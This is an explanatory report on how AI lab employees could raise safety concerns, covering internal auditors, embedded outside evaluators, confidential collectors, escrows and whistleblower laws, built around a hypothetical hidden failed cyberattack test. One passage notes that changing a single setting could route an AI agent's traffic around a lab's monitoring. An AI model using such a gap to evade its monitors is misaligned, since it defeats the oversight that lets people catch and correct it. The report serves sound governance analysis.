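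An administration can also leave the job empty. The State Department, the Environmental Protection Agency and the foreign aid agency USAID had no confirmed inspector general when NOTUS wrote. Acting inspectors have the same legal powers, but one who wants the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the people who fill it. In 2016 the inspectors' council told Senate leaders that a permanent inspector has more authority to set policy and will inevitably seem more independent. Some of the inspectors and staff GAO surveyed for a 2018 report disagreed, pointing out that acting inspectors are usually career officials who follow the same standards. These are opinions from people with an interest in defending their offices, and they don't show whether acting inspectors investigate less.

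### The bodies that hear retaliation complaints

An inspector general can investigate what a federal employee reports, but an employee who suffers retaliation usually depends on two other bodies. The Office of Special Counsel investigates the complaint and can seek a remedy. The Merit Systems Protection Board decides appeals and can order an agency to reinstate the employee. Unlike inspectors general, the special counsel and the board's members had fixed terms, and by law the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

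Trump dismissed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, and a board member, Cathy Harris, in February 2025. Harris told CBS News that she had received no reason. Judges initially reinstated both. An appeals court then let Dellinger's removal take effect during the litigation, and he dropped his case because he thought a Supreme Court fight could take a year and his office would be devastated by then. Harris continued, but in May 2025 the Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement while the case went on (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Grants Emergency Motion on President’s Removal Power*, 2025).

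The board needs two of its three members to decide appeals, and for several months of 2025 it didn't have them. It also lacked them between 2017 and 2022, without any mass dismissal, because the Senate confirmed nobody, and more than 3,500 cases piled up. Even fired employees with strong cases had to wait, so leaving seats empty can delay a remedy as effectively as dismissing members.

The law firm Ogletree Deakins says *Slaughter* may let presidents remove board members at will. Ordinary federal employees have so far kept more of their protection. Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge* that in October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's argument that civil service law usurps presidential power.

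### Should anyone be able to remove the watchdog?

Many reformers want the law to let a president remove an inspector general only for cause, such as misconduct or neglect of duty. Tirole's model supports this. *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (Garvey, 2021) quotes the Supreme Court's description of removal as "a powerful tool for control" and argues that restricting it is perhaps the most effective way for Congress to encourage independence.

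Opponents reply that a watchdog whom nobody can remove is accountable to nobody. An inspector general may be lazy, biased or abusive towards staff, and poor performance is much harder to prove than misconduct. Inspectors face some checks, including reviews by other inspectors' offices and a committee of their council that examines allegations against them. But most of the committee's members are inspectors general, and in May 2026 GAO recommended several changes to its procedures. The objection is strong for an inspector who investigates too little, because an office that opens no cases gives people little to complain about.

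A fixed term partly solves the problem, since a bad inspector will eventually leave. Almost all inspectors general serve indefinitely. The Postal Service's inspector general has a seven-year term but can be reappointed any number of times, so an inspector near the end of a term has a reason to please the people who decide on reappointment. A single long term without renewal removes that incentive, though an inspector may still hope for a good job afterwards.

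The rules for smaller agencies offer options between removal at will and a job for life. A board that runs an agency can remove the inspector general only if two-thirds of its members agree in writing. Removing the Postal Service's inspector general requires cause and the agreement of seven of the nine governors and three commissioners from the service's regulator. The police board can remove the Capitol Police inspector general only by a unanimous vote.

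Suppose a lab has nine directors, and the chief executive can count on five votes, including their own.

| Votes needed to remove the inspector | Can the chief executive's five votes do it? | Directors needed to save a bad inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (five) | Yes | Five |
| Two-thirds (six) | No | Four |
| Seven of nine | No | Three |
| Unanimous | No | One |

Requiring a unanimous board vote to remove the inspector gives the most protection against the chief executive, but it also lets one friend on the board keep an incompetent inspector in place. A two-thirds vote would be enough in this example. If the chief executive had six reliable votes, the lab would need the stricter seven-vote rule, or a rule that executives can't vote on the inspector's removal.

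### An inspector inside an AI lab

The closest corporate equivalent is internal audit. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that labs should have one. Internal auditors check whether a company's risk management works, and they report to the board, usually through its audit committee, instead of to the managers they examine. Schuett thinks they could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He acknowledges that auditors slow work down, that they can help only if they recognise bad practice, and that senior management can capture them.

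At the engineer's lab, an auditor who compared the test logs with the launch review before every release could find the missing cyberattack test without anyone reporting it. Because this check would cover every launch, it wouldn't expose a reporter. Few labs seem close to having such a check, judging by the comparison of safety frameworks described earlier. An auditor should also take reports from staff, since tips uncover far more fraud than internal audits do.

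The auditor shouldn't design the safety process, even though the lab may want the auditor's expertise. Both the Biden and Trump administrations have involved inspectors general in planning anti-fraud programmes, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the inspectors may later have to criticise procedures they helped create. An auditor who wrote the rules for launch reviews would have a similar reason to overlook a flaw in them.

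The delay in 2019 shows the risk of relying on executives to pass on a report. Suppose the auditor confirms the engineer's report in four days, with the launch ten days away.

| How the finding reaches the board | Day it arrives | Time before or after launch |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor sends it to the chief executive and the board together | 4 | 10 days before |
| The chief executive has seven days to forward it | 11 | 3 days before |
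| The chief executive's lawyers dispute the scope and add the 23 days lost in 2019 | 34 | 20 days after |

Sending the finding to the chief executive and the board at the same time has almost no downside. The chief executive can still add comments, but the board doesn't have to wait for them.

A lab's equivalent of Congress is much harder to find. A board has the formal power to question executives and stop a launch, but its members usually own shares or were chosen by people who do. Congress has its own staff and budget, and members of the rival party gain by exposing the administration, while few directors gain anything by exposing a chief executive. Even Congress doesn't always act. Senators from both parties asked Trump for his reasons after the 2025 removals, but Congress didn't restore anyone to office.

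A lab could send the auditor's reports to people who gain nothing from a launch. Anthropic, for example, has set up a trust that can elect a majority of its directors, and the trustees hold no shares in the company. They would be better placed than most directors to hear that an executive had hidden a test, if they had technical staff and a right to see the logs. The second recipient could also be an outside evaluator or a government agency, if the lab or the law gave it the right to receive reports.

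A company has more freedom than Congress to restrict removal. Slaughter concerns the president's power over the executive branch and doesn't stop a private employer from promising its auditor a fixed term and dismissal only for cause. Courts rarely force a company to keep employing someone, but a lab could make breaking the promise expensive by agreeing to owe the auditor full pay for the rest of the term. It could also require 30 days' notice to the board and the second recipient, with the auditor keeping access to the logs throughout. A 30-day notice requirement did little to protect the dismissed inspectors general, but here it would cover the engineer's two-week countdown.

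None of these protections helps much if the chief executive can change the board. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within a week he was back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. A lab could guard against this by copying the Postal Service and requiring an outside body to agree before anyone removes the auditor.

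## Neutral third parties: evaluators, confidential collectors and the public

By late 2026, an engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI who didn't trust anyone on the company's payroll could find outside evaluators working in the same building. These evaluators can read a test log, and a good one would see why a missing cyberattack test matters. Whether the engineer could safely approach them depends largely on what the lab and the evaluators have agreed.

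The first embedded assessments were small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they couldn't query the model involved, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. In September the chief executives of both companies promised evaluators the kind of access employees have.

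### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team this access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets an independence standard under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

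A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The first three evaluate AI models, while Goodfire studies their internal workings.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
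| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company can redact | Non-public information, in METR's November assessment | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can say about redactions | Whether its findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they affected its conclusions |

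Fees are a smaller problem than they might seem. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff will take payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and desks. METR is funded by donations, but has also received access and free model use from several labs. Goodfire differs in that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be useful, but Goodfire would be a poor choice to receive a complaint about an OpenAI executive.

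The labs have more influence through access than through money, because both companies host assessors voluntarily and can stop. OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so the public would at least know about a refusal.

A month before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

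METR's conduct since then is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator anxious to please Anthropic could easily have left that out. Still, this was one disagreement, and METR accepted the company's main conclusion. Gyges's point that Anthropic can end the arrangement also still stands.

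Safety researchers had a different complaint about OpenAI's agreements, telling NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell far short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Transluce also describes its own access as not comparable to that level. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027.

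### Redactions and delays

METR's other November publication shows how much a company can remove without vetoing anything. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of that evidence.

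Redaction matters less if someone with authority gets the full text. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes directly to that committee. This resembles the dual reporting of inspectors general, except that the second recipient, the committee, is part of the organisation under review.

Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The engineer's model might count as internal-only until the day it launches, which is when the public would most need to know about the missing test.

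The other risk is delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security hole, because publishing it early would help attackers. But if the lab had even 30 days to respond to a finding about the missing test, the model would have been on sale for two weeks before anyone outside heard of the finding. An agreement could avoid this by requiring any finding about a pending launch to go to the board immediately, whatever the publication date.

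### If the engineer talks to an assessor

Suppose the engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a result has disappeared from the launch review. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

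This rule is defensible, since an assessor shouldn't publish office gossip as a finding. But asking OpenAI to attest that someone removed a test would reveal that an employee had mentioned it, and the executive could probably guess who. A careful evaluator would instead request the logs of every test for that model.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its working conditions, which it calls "meta-transparency", as essential to the pilot. That right helps the public judge how far to trust an assessment, but it doesn't protect the employee who helped with the assessment.

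None of this is a reporting channel yet. Transluce's published terms cover access, payment, staffing, disputes and publication, but give employees no way to bring it a concern. *Embedded Assessments* mentions that staff may reveal concerns they haven't raised with management, but lists this among the information-handling problems of giving evaluators access to staff. The October dismissals have probably made such conversations rarer, since Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's staff were now guessing what was allowed.

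A lab could fix much of this by adding one sentence to its policy on raising concerns, allowing any employee to take an AI safety concern to an embedded assessor without asking permission first. They would also need to talk away from company systems. Assessors typically use company laptops, and the lab may log what they do and would have a record of any message sent to them through its chat software.

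### What protects the evaluator

An evaluator who takes up the engineer's concern becomes a reporter too. The September paper sets out a sequence of recipients for evaluators to escalate to, from a senior safety employee to the board and finally the government. The first pilot at Anthropic appears to have had no such procedure. Anthropic fixed one monitoring bug within a day of hearing about it, but METR's report doesn't describe any agreed next step in case the company refused.

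For the government stage, *Embedded Assessments* suggests a separate, largely unredacted report. The lab and the evaluator would agree beforehand which body receives it, what level of danger justifies it and what they may still leave out. However, the paper's recommendations for immediate adoption include reporting only as far as the board, and it lists reporting to government among the later extensions.

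The paper also proposes a contractual safe harbour, in which the lab promises not to sue evaluators for good-faith testing within the agreed scope or for reporting through the agreed process. To reduce the influence of rewards and friendships, evaluators could wait a fixed period before taking a job at a lab they had assessed or at one of its competitors, and teams could rotate between assessments.

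These protections work best for problems that the lab expected the evaluator to look for. If the agreement covers only monitoring AI agents, an evaluator who asks why a cyberattack test is missing from a launch file may fall outside the safe harbour. The protections also cover the individual better than the organisation. The lab can keep its promise not to sue but decline another assessment, so evaluators need to be able to report publicly that the lab ended an arrangement early, and why they think it did.

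### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, began collecting reports of near misses in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports, because NASA understands aviation but has no power to punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 and has received more than two million reports. The FAA still provides most of its funding.

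A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic fills in a form, writing their name and contact details on a strip at the top. Analysts read the account and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then sends the strip back, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy, so nobody can later force it to reveal the reporter's name. It removes or generalises dates, times and other identifying details before adding the account to a public database.

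A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days can use the returned strip to avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, such as from radar records. The mistake must have been unintentional, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must not show that the pilot is unfit to fly. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. FAA regulations separately prevent the agency from using the reports themselves for enforcement, except for reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

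The FAA could in principle cut the funding it gives NASA, but that wouldn't reveal the names of past reporters. A recipient of reports can therefore take money from a body that reporters fear and still protect their identities, provided it destroys the names quickly.

The drawback is that NASA's reporting system can't establish wrongdoing, because NASA doesn't investigate and a voluntary account without a name is poor evidence against another person. NASA can still warn the FAA or an airport that a chart is confusing, and someone can correct the chart without finding out which pilot misread it.

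AI labs have many problems of this sort. During the first pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could route an AI agent's traffic around the company's monitoring. Other labs may have the same weakness, and could check for it without knowing where it was found or who found it. An engineer who had accidentally disabled a monitor would have more reason to admit it to a confidential collector than to a manager.

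The immunity the FAA offers would be harder to copy. The FAA can waive penalties because it imposes them, but an AI engineer fears being fired, and only the employer can promise not to do that. Airlines deal with this through separate agreements with the FAA and, usually, the pilots' union. Removing identifying details also hides less in a small industry, where only a handful of labs could have trained the model described in a report.

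A NASA-style collector wouldn't help the engineer much in any case. The engineer's complaint is that an executive deliberately hid a result, and a report that left out the executive's name, the model and the date couldn't stop the launch.

### An escrow with a threshold of three

The first person to accuse a powerful colleague takes most of the risk, and later accusers are safer and easier to believe. *Information Escrows* (Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, 2012) proposed a way to avoid going first. A reporter deposits a complaint with a neutral holder, who passes it on only if enough other people have deposited complaints about the same person. Until then, neither the accused person nor the employer sees the complaint.

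Callisto, a non-profit, brought the idea to US campuses in 2015 for reports of sexual assault. A student can record what happened and identify the attacker, and the system checks whether another student has identified the same person. At first Callisto told the college when two records matched. It later changed the design so that a counsellor explains the legal options to each student, who then decides whether to report.

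Suppose an escrow for lab employees releases a report once three people have complained about the same launch review. In the earlier example, an engineer who reported alone to a captured recipient had a 40% chance of gaining 10 and a 30% chance of losing 20, and so stayed silent.

Now assume that punishing three people for the same complaint would look so much like retaliation that each faces only a 10% risk of being punished. The chance of success stays at 40%. Each of the other people who know about the test has an independent 50% chance of depositing a complaint.

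| People who know, including the engineer | Chance that the escrow releases the report | Expected gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | 94% | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| Four | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Three | 25% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Two | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With three or more people, the engineer has a reason to deposit the complaint even if a match is unlikely. Both the gain and the risk arise only if the escrow releases the report, so a deposit that never matches leaves the engineer almost no worse off.

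If only two people witness a problem, an escrow that releases complaints only after three people file will never release theirs, however detailed and truthful, and the model would still launch on schedule. The escrow can even make things worse, because someone who would have risked reporting alone may deposit a complaint and wait. Serious AI safety concerns are likely to have few witnesses, since labs restrict the most dangerous results to small groups.

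Lowering the threshold to two reports has limited benefit, because a second report from the same team was rare in the Bangladeshi factory survey.

A deadline would solve part of the problem. The engineer could instruct the escrow to send the complaint to the board's safety committee three days before launch if nobody else had come forward. The engineer would then bear the full risk of reporting alone, but only after waiting eleven days for someone else to complain.

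The executive could also try to trap the engineer by asking two loyal colleagues to deposit matching complaints in an escrow. If the engineer had already deposited one, the three complaints would meet the threshold and the report would go out. Callisto's later design offers some protection because a counsellor speaks to each depositor before any release, and may notice that two of them know oddly little about the test.

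### Help before a report

Before choosing a recipient, the engineer may want to know whether the concern is sound and what they could lose by reporting it. Through AIWI's Third Opinion service, AI insiders can put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together. AIWI's Contact Hub also puts insiders in touch with specialised non-profits and free legal counsel, and its Defense Grants provide financial support.

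The engineer might ask whether it is normal to leave a failed test out of a launch review if the model failed only after some coaxing. An expert could answer that without knowing which lab it was. If the expert says labs often do this because a later version passed, the engineer has avoided making a damaging accusation. If the expert is alarmed, the engineer can go to a lawyer with a clearer account.

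AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer before taking any high-stakes concern further, including inside the company. The company's own lawyers must act in the company's interest. AIWI also warns that a promise in a company policy may not be enforceable, because standard US employment contracts often let the employer dismiss staff at will.

These services are hard for a lab to capture because it neither funds nor hosts them, and they need very little of its information. But they can't open the launch file or delay a release.

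### Jacob Coxon and the limits of going public

Going public is the hardest channel to capture, because the reported party can't dismiss the recipients and the company can't recall a post once millions of people have read it. It also harms the reporter the most, since they give up anonymity and usually lose their job.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, described earlier, shows how quickly this can work. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within three days. Their proposals ranged from a compulsory "kill switch" to a pause on advanced AI. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee, which had wide support, although some members worried that it would clash with existing committees.

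The people who control the House timetable showed much less urgency. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the November election. The Speaker planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres, and there was no sign of a broader push on AI. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said such extreme predictions usually damaged a person's credibility.

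Coxon warned Congress about the whole industry but gave it no specific incident to investigate, which may partly explain why the response was so broad. In the engineer's case, a committee could have demanded the launch review, but a general fear that AI will kill everyone gives it no particular record to subpoena.

The risk of speaking publicly also depends on what the person says. Coxon gave up equity, but two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, repeated the warning under their own names. A lab whose leaders discuss extinction in public can tolerate such a warning. It would probably react very differently to a post saying that a named executive had removed a named test. The engineer who wrote it would have to choose between publishing the log as proof and making an accusation the company could deny.

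### Trade secrets and dangerous information

Labs have a serious objection to letting employees take concerns outside the lab. A test log may contain a working attack plan, and details of how a lab trains its models could help a rival. A well-meaning employee can misjudge either risk, and a disclosure can't be undone.

This objection is strong against publishing everything but much weaker against telling an outside recipient who keeps secrets. Anthropic gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions because it can't publish all the information relevant to its safety work. If six METR employees can safely read such material on company computers, it is also safe for an engineer to tell them which file to open.

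Different recipients also need different parts of the report.

| Part of the report | Who needs it |
|---|---|
| A failed test is missing from the launch review | The board and the assessor before launch, and the public afterwards |
| The test log and the review's edit history | The assessor and the board's technical advisers, on company systems |
| The attack plan itself | The few experts who have to judge or fix the danger |

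The public can learn that a lab hid a failed test without learning how to carry out the attack.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason not to rely too heavily on trusted insiders. The science of how people might lose control of AI is young and has no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control, so Cotra doubts that anyone can build safety standards on opaque judgments. If METR and Anthropic disagree about evidence that nobody else can see, other researchers can't help settle the question. This applies less to the engineer's complaint, because a trusted reader can easily check whether a result is missing from a file. Whether the result should have stopped the launch is much more a matter of judgment, so outside researchers would need to see more of the evidence.

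The company shouldn't make the final decision about what counts as secret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed allowing redactions only for information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, and not for findings that are merely unfavourable. But a failed test two weeks before a launch is almost always commercially sensitive, so a lab could still use that exception to redact it. A lab could let a board committee or an agreed outside expert read the disputed passage and decide. If the lab won't show the passage to either, the engineer needs a recipient with the legal power to demand it.

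## Government recipients and the AI whistleblower laws

A government agency can demand the launch review and its edit history, and the lab can't dismiss the official who asks for them. That helps the engineer only if a law protects employees who report to the agency and the agency has the power and will to act.

The laws and bills differ most in which concerns they protect. Some cover only breaches of law, while others also cover dangers that break no law.

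| Law and status | Who it protects | Concerns that count | Who can receive them | What the company must build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Employees who handle the risk of serious incidents | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | An anonymous channel, at large developers |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Anyone with a work link, including contractors and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | EU AI Office, national authorities, the company | A confidential channel with an impartial handler, at firms with 50 or more workers |
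| New York Labor Law 740, in force | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Any public body, supervisors | No channel, only a notice of rights |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792), pending | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | US attorney general, regulators, police, Congress, managers | No channel |
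| Great American AI Act, a draft | Employees, independent contractors | Breaches of federal AI law | Not listed in the sponsors' summary | No channel |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 added a whistleblower chapter, sections 1107 to 1107.2, to California's Labor Code. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI identified only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both thresholds, though the list is probably longer now.

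The older section 1102.5 already protects any lab employee who reports a breach of SB 53. Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. LawAI thinks this definition could cover a large share of a lab's staff or only part of its safety team, and a court may have to decide. An engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities probably qualifies, but a contractor doing the same tests doesn't, and neither does an evaluator from an outside organisation such as METR.

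The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than a billion dollars of property. It must also involve an AI model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

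The engineer's concern doesn't fit any of these. The model helped a person plan a cyberattack, and LawAI points out that the definition excludes human-directed attacks of any size. An engineer who tells the attorney general only that the model is dangerous may therefore have no protection under the new chapter.

Reporting a breach of the law would be safer. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. If the framework requires leaders to consider test results before a release, removing a result could already be a breach two weeks before the launch. But the statute defines a framework as a plan for managing catastrophic risks, so the lab's lawyers could argue that a chapter on human-directed attacks isn't part of it.

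California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaches its duties, but has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports, but LawAI finds that it lacks clear powers to make a company change what it is doing. SB 53's main achievement was to protect reports of dangers that break no law, but the recipients are least able to act on these reports.

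Reporting to the attorney general also protects identity poorly. The law exempts employees' reports from public records requests but doesn't require the attorney general to accept anonymous reports or keep names confidential. The attorney general may also pass a report on to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, a list that doesn't include the reporter's identity.

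### Who sees a report and who investigates it

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any actions taken in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

SB 53's quarterly rule improves on OpenAI's policy, under which Compliance and its experts decide whether a safety concern goes to the board. The rule removes that choice for the reports it covers, so a compliance officer under pressure from an executive can't legally keep such a report from the directors indefinitely.

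If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share it with that person no longer applies. This exception is much weaker than recusal.

| Person | Must the company send them the quarterly report? | Does SB 53 bar them from investigating or deciding? |
|---|---|---|
| Officer the report accuses | No, but the law doesn't forbid it | No |
| Officer who was involved but whom the report doesn't accuse | Yes | No |
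| Officer who works for the accused officer | Yes | No |
| Research executive who isn't an officer or director | No | No |

The exclusion removes one way for an accused officer to learn about a complaint, but it doesn't determine who runs the channel, collects the test logs or decides whether the omission mattered. LawAI notes that the law doesn't define a "reasonable" process, so the company could assign it to its own lawyers or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. A court could well find it unreasonable for the accused to investigate themselves, but a ruling would probably come long after the launch.

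The exclusion also depends on what the engineer writes. Accusing an officer by name keeps that officer off the distribution list, but as the earlier example showed, a more specific report is easier to trace. An engineer who reports only that a test is missing, to be harder to identify, leaves every officer on the list.

If the lab shares reports only once every 91 days, there is about a 15% chance that the next round falls within the 14 days before launch. The first monthly update may also come after launch.

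The law also lets an employee use the internal channel in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel as the law intends and have no claim if the company fired them for it. LawAI adds that the law doesn't explicitly stop companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

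Other critics focus on how few people and problems the law covers. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* welcomes the internal channel and the requirement to tell staff their rights, but argues that the law's limits may discourage employees with reasonable concerns. Some limits are needed to protect trade secrets, but they should not depend on whether a human ordered the attack, because a model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital is no less dangerous than one that does so on its own.

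### The EU's impartiality rule

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive specifies who follows up a report, which SB 53 does not. A company with 50 or more workers must appoint an "impartial person or department" to do so. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. Staff outside the team that handles reports may not learn the reporter's identity unless the reporter consents or a narrow legal exception applies.

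The directive sets a less demanding standard for impartiality. Its preamble suggests that in smaller companies a chief compliance, human resources or legal officer who reports directly to the head of the organisation could do the job. That would keep a research executive out of the case, but it wouldn't protect a compliance officer investigating the chief executive, who may control that officer's job.

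Under the directive, a reporter can skip the company and report directly to a public authority, whose channel must be independent and autonomous. The authority normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. The directive also protects people who go public if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer, or that someone may conceal or destroy evidence. None of the American laws and bills in the table has an equivalent.

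The directive protects only reports of certain breaches of EU law, while New York protects reports of dangers. Some dangers can still be reported as breaches under the directive, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists offensive cyber capabilities among those risks, so ignoring a failed cyberattack test could be a breach even if a human would direct the attack.

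The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which the office can ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions. In the engineer's case, an investigator will probably need to ask which version of the model failed.

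The EU's AI whistleblower tool was open for eight months before the law protected the people who used it. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted that early users would be exposed to retaliation until August 2026. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers that same month, and can now demand information, impose fines and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw a model. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

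An engineer in San Francisco who works on a model sold in Europe appears eligible to use the tool. But European law would offer little help if an American employer fired the engineer under a Californian contract, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among its recipients.

### New York's simpler test

New York Labor Law 740 isn't specific to AI, but it may fit the missing test better than SB 53 does. Since 2022 it has protected employees, former employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's practice breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger doesn't have to threaten 50 people, and LawAI notes that serious harm to one person can be enough. It also doesn't matter whether a human directs the attack.

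The recipient can be almost any public body, including a legislature, court, regulator or police force. The employee must normally first make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, which would alert the lab. There are exceptions, for example when the employee reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence or when the danger is serious and imminent. An engineer who believes that someone has already removed a result from a file has a good argument for the first exception.

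The New York law protects the engineer while they look for someone willing to act, but it doesn't require the lab to build an internal channel or the public body to investigate. It's also of limited use because the industry's main employers are in California, and someone who works in San Francisco can't choose to be covered by New York law.

### Four proposals in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bring the whole country closer to New York's standard. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the Senate sent it to committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but ask for many changes (*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026).

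Their most important objection is to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" in the bill's definition of a protected concern. Because the bill covers a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, a reporter would have to show both that the danger exists and that the company dealt with it badly. Gitau and colleagues say no comparable statute has this requirement, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. In the engineer's case, the lab could open a review of the missing test on Monday, launch the model the following week and argue in court that it had responded.

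They also object that the bill covers breaches of federal law but not of state law, although most American AI safety rules are state laws. An engineer who reported that the lab had broken SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections. The bill also leaves out staff of outside evaluation organisations that have agreements with a lab but no employment contract, so an evaluator who found the missing test would have less protection than the engineer who ran it. This gap will matter more as more labs let evaluators in.

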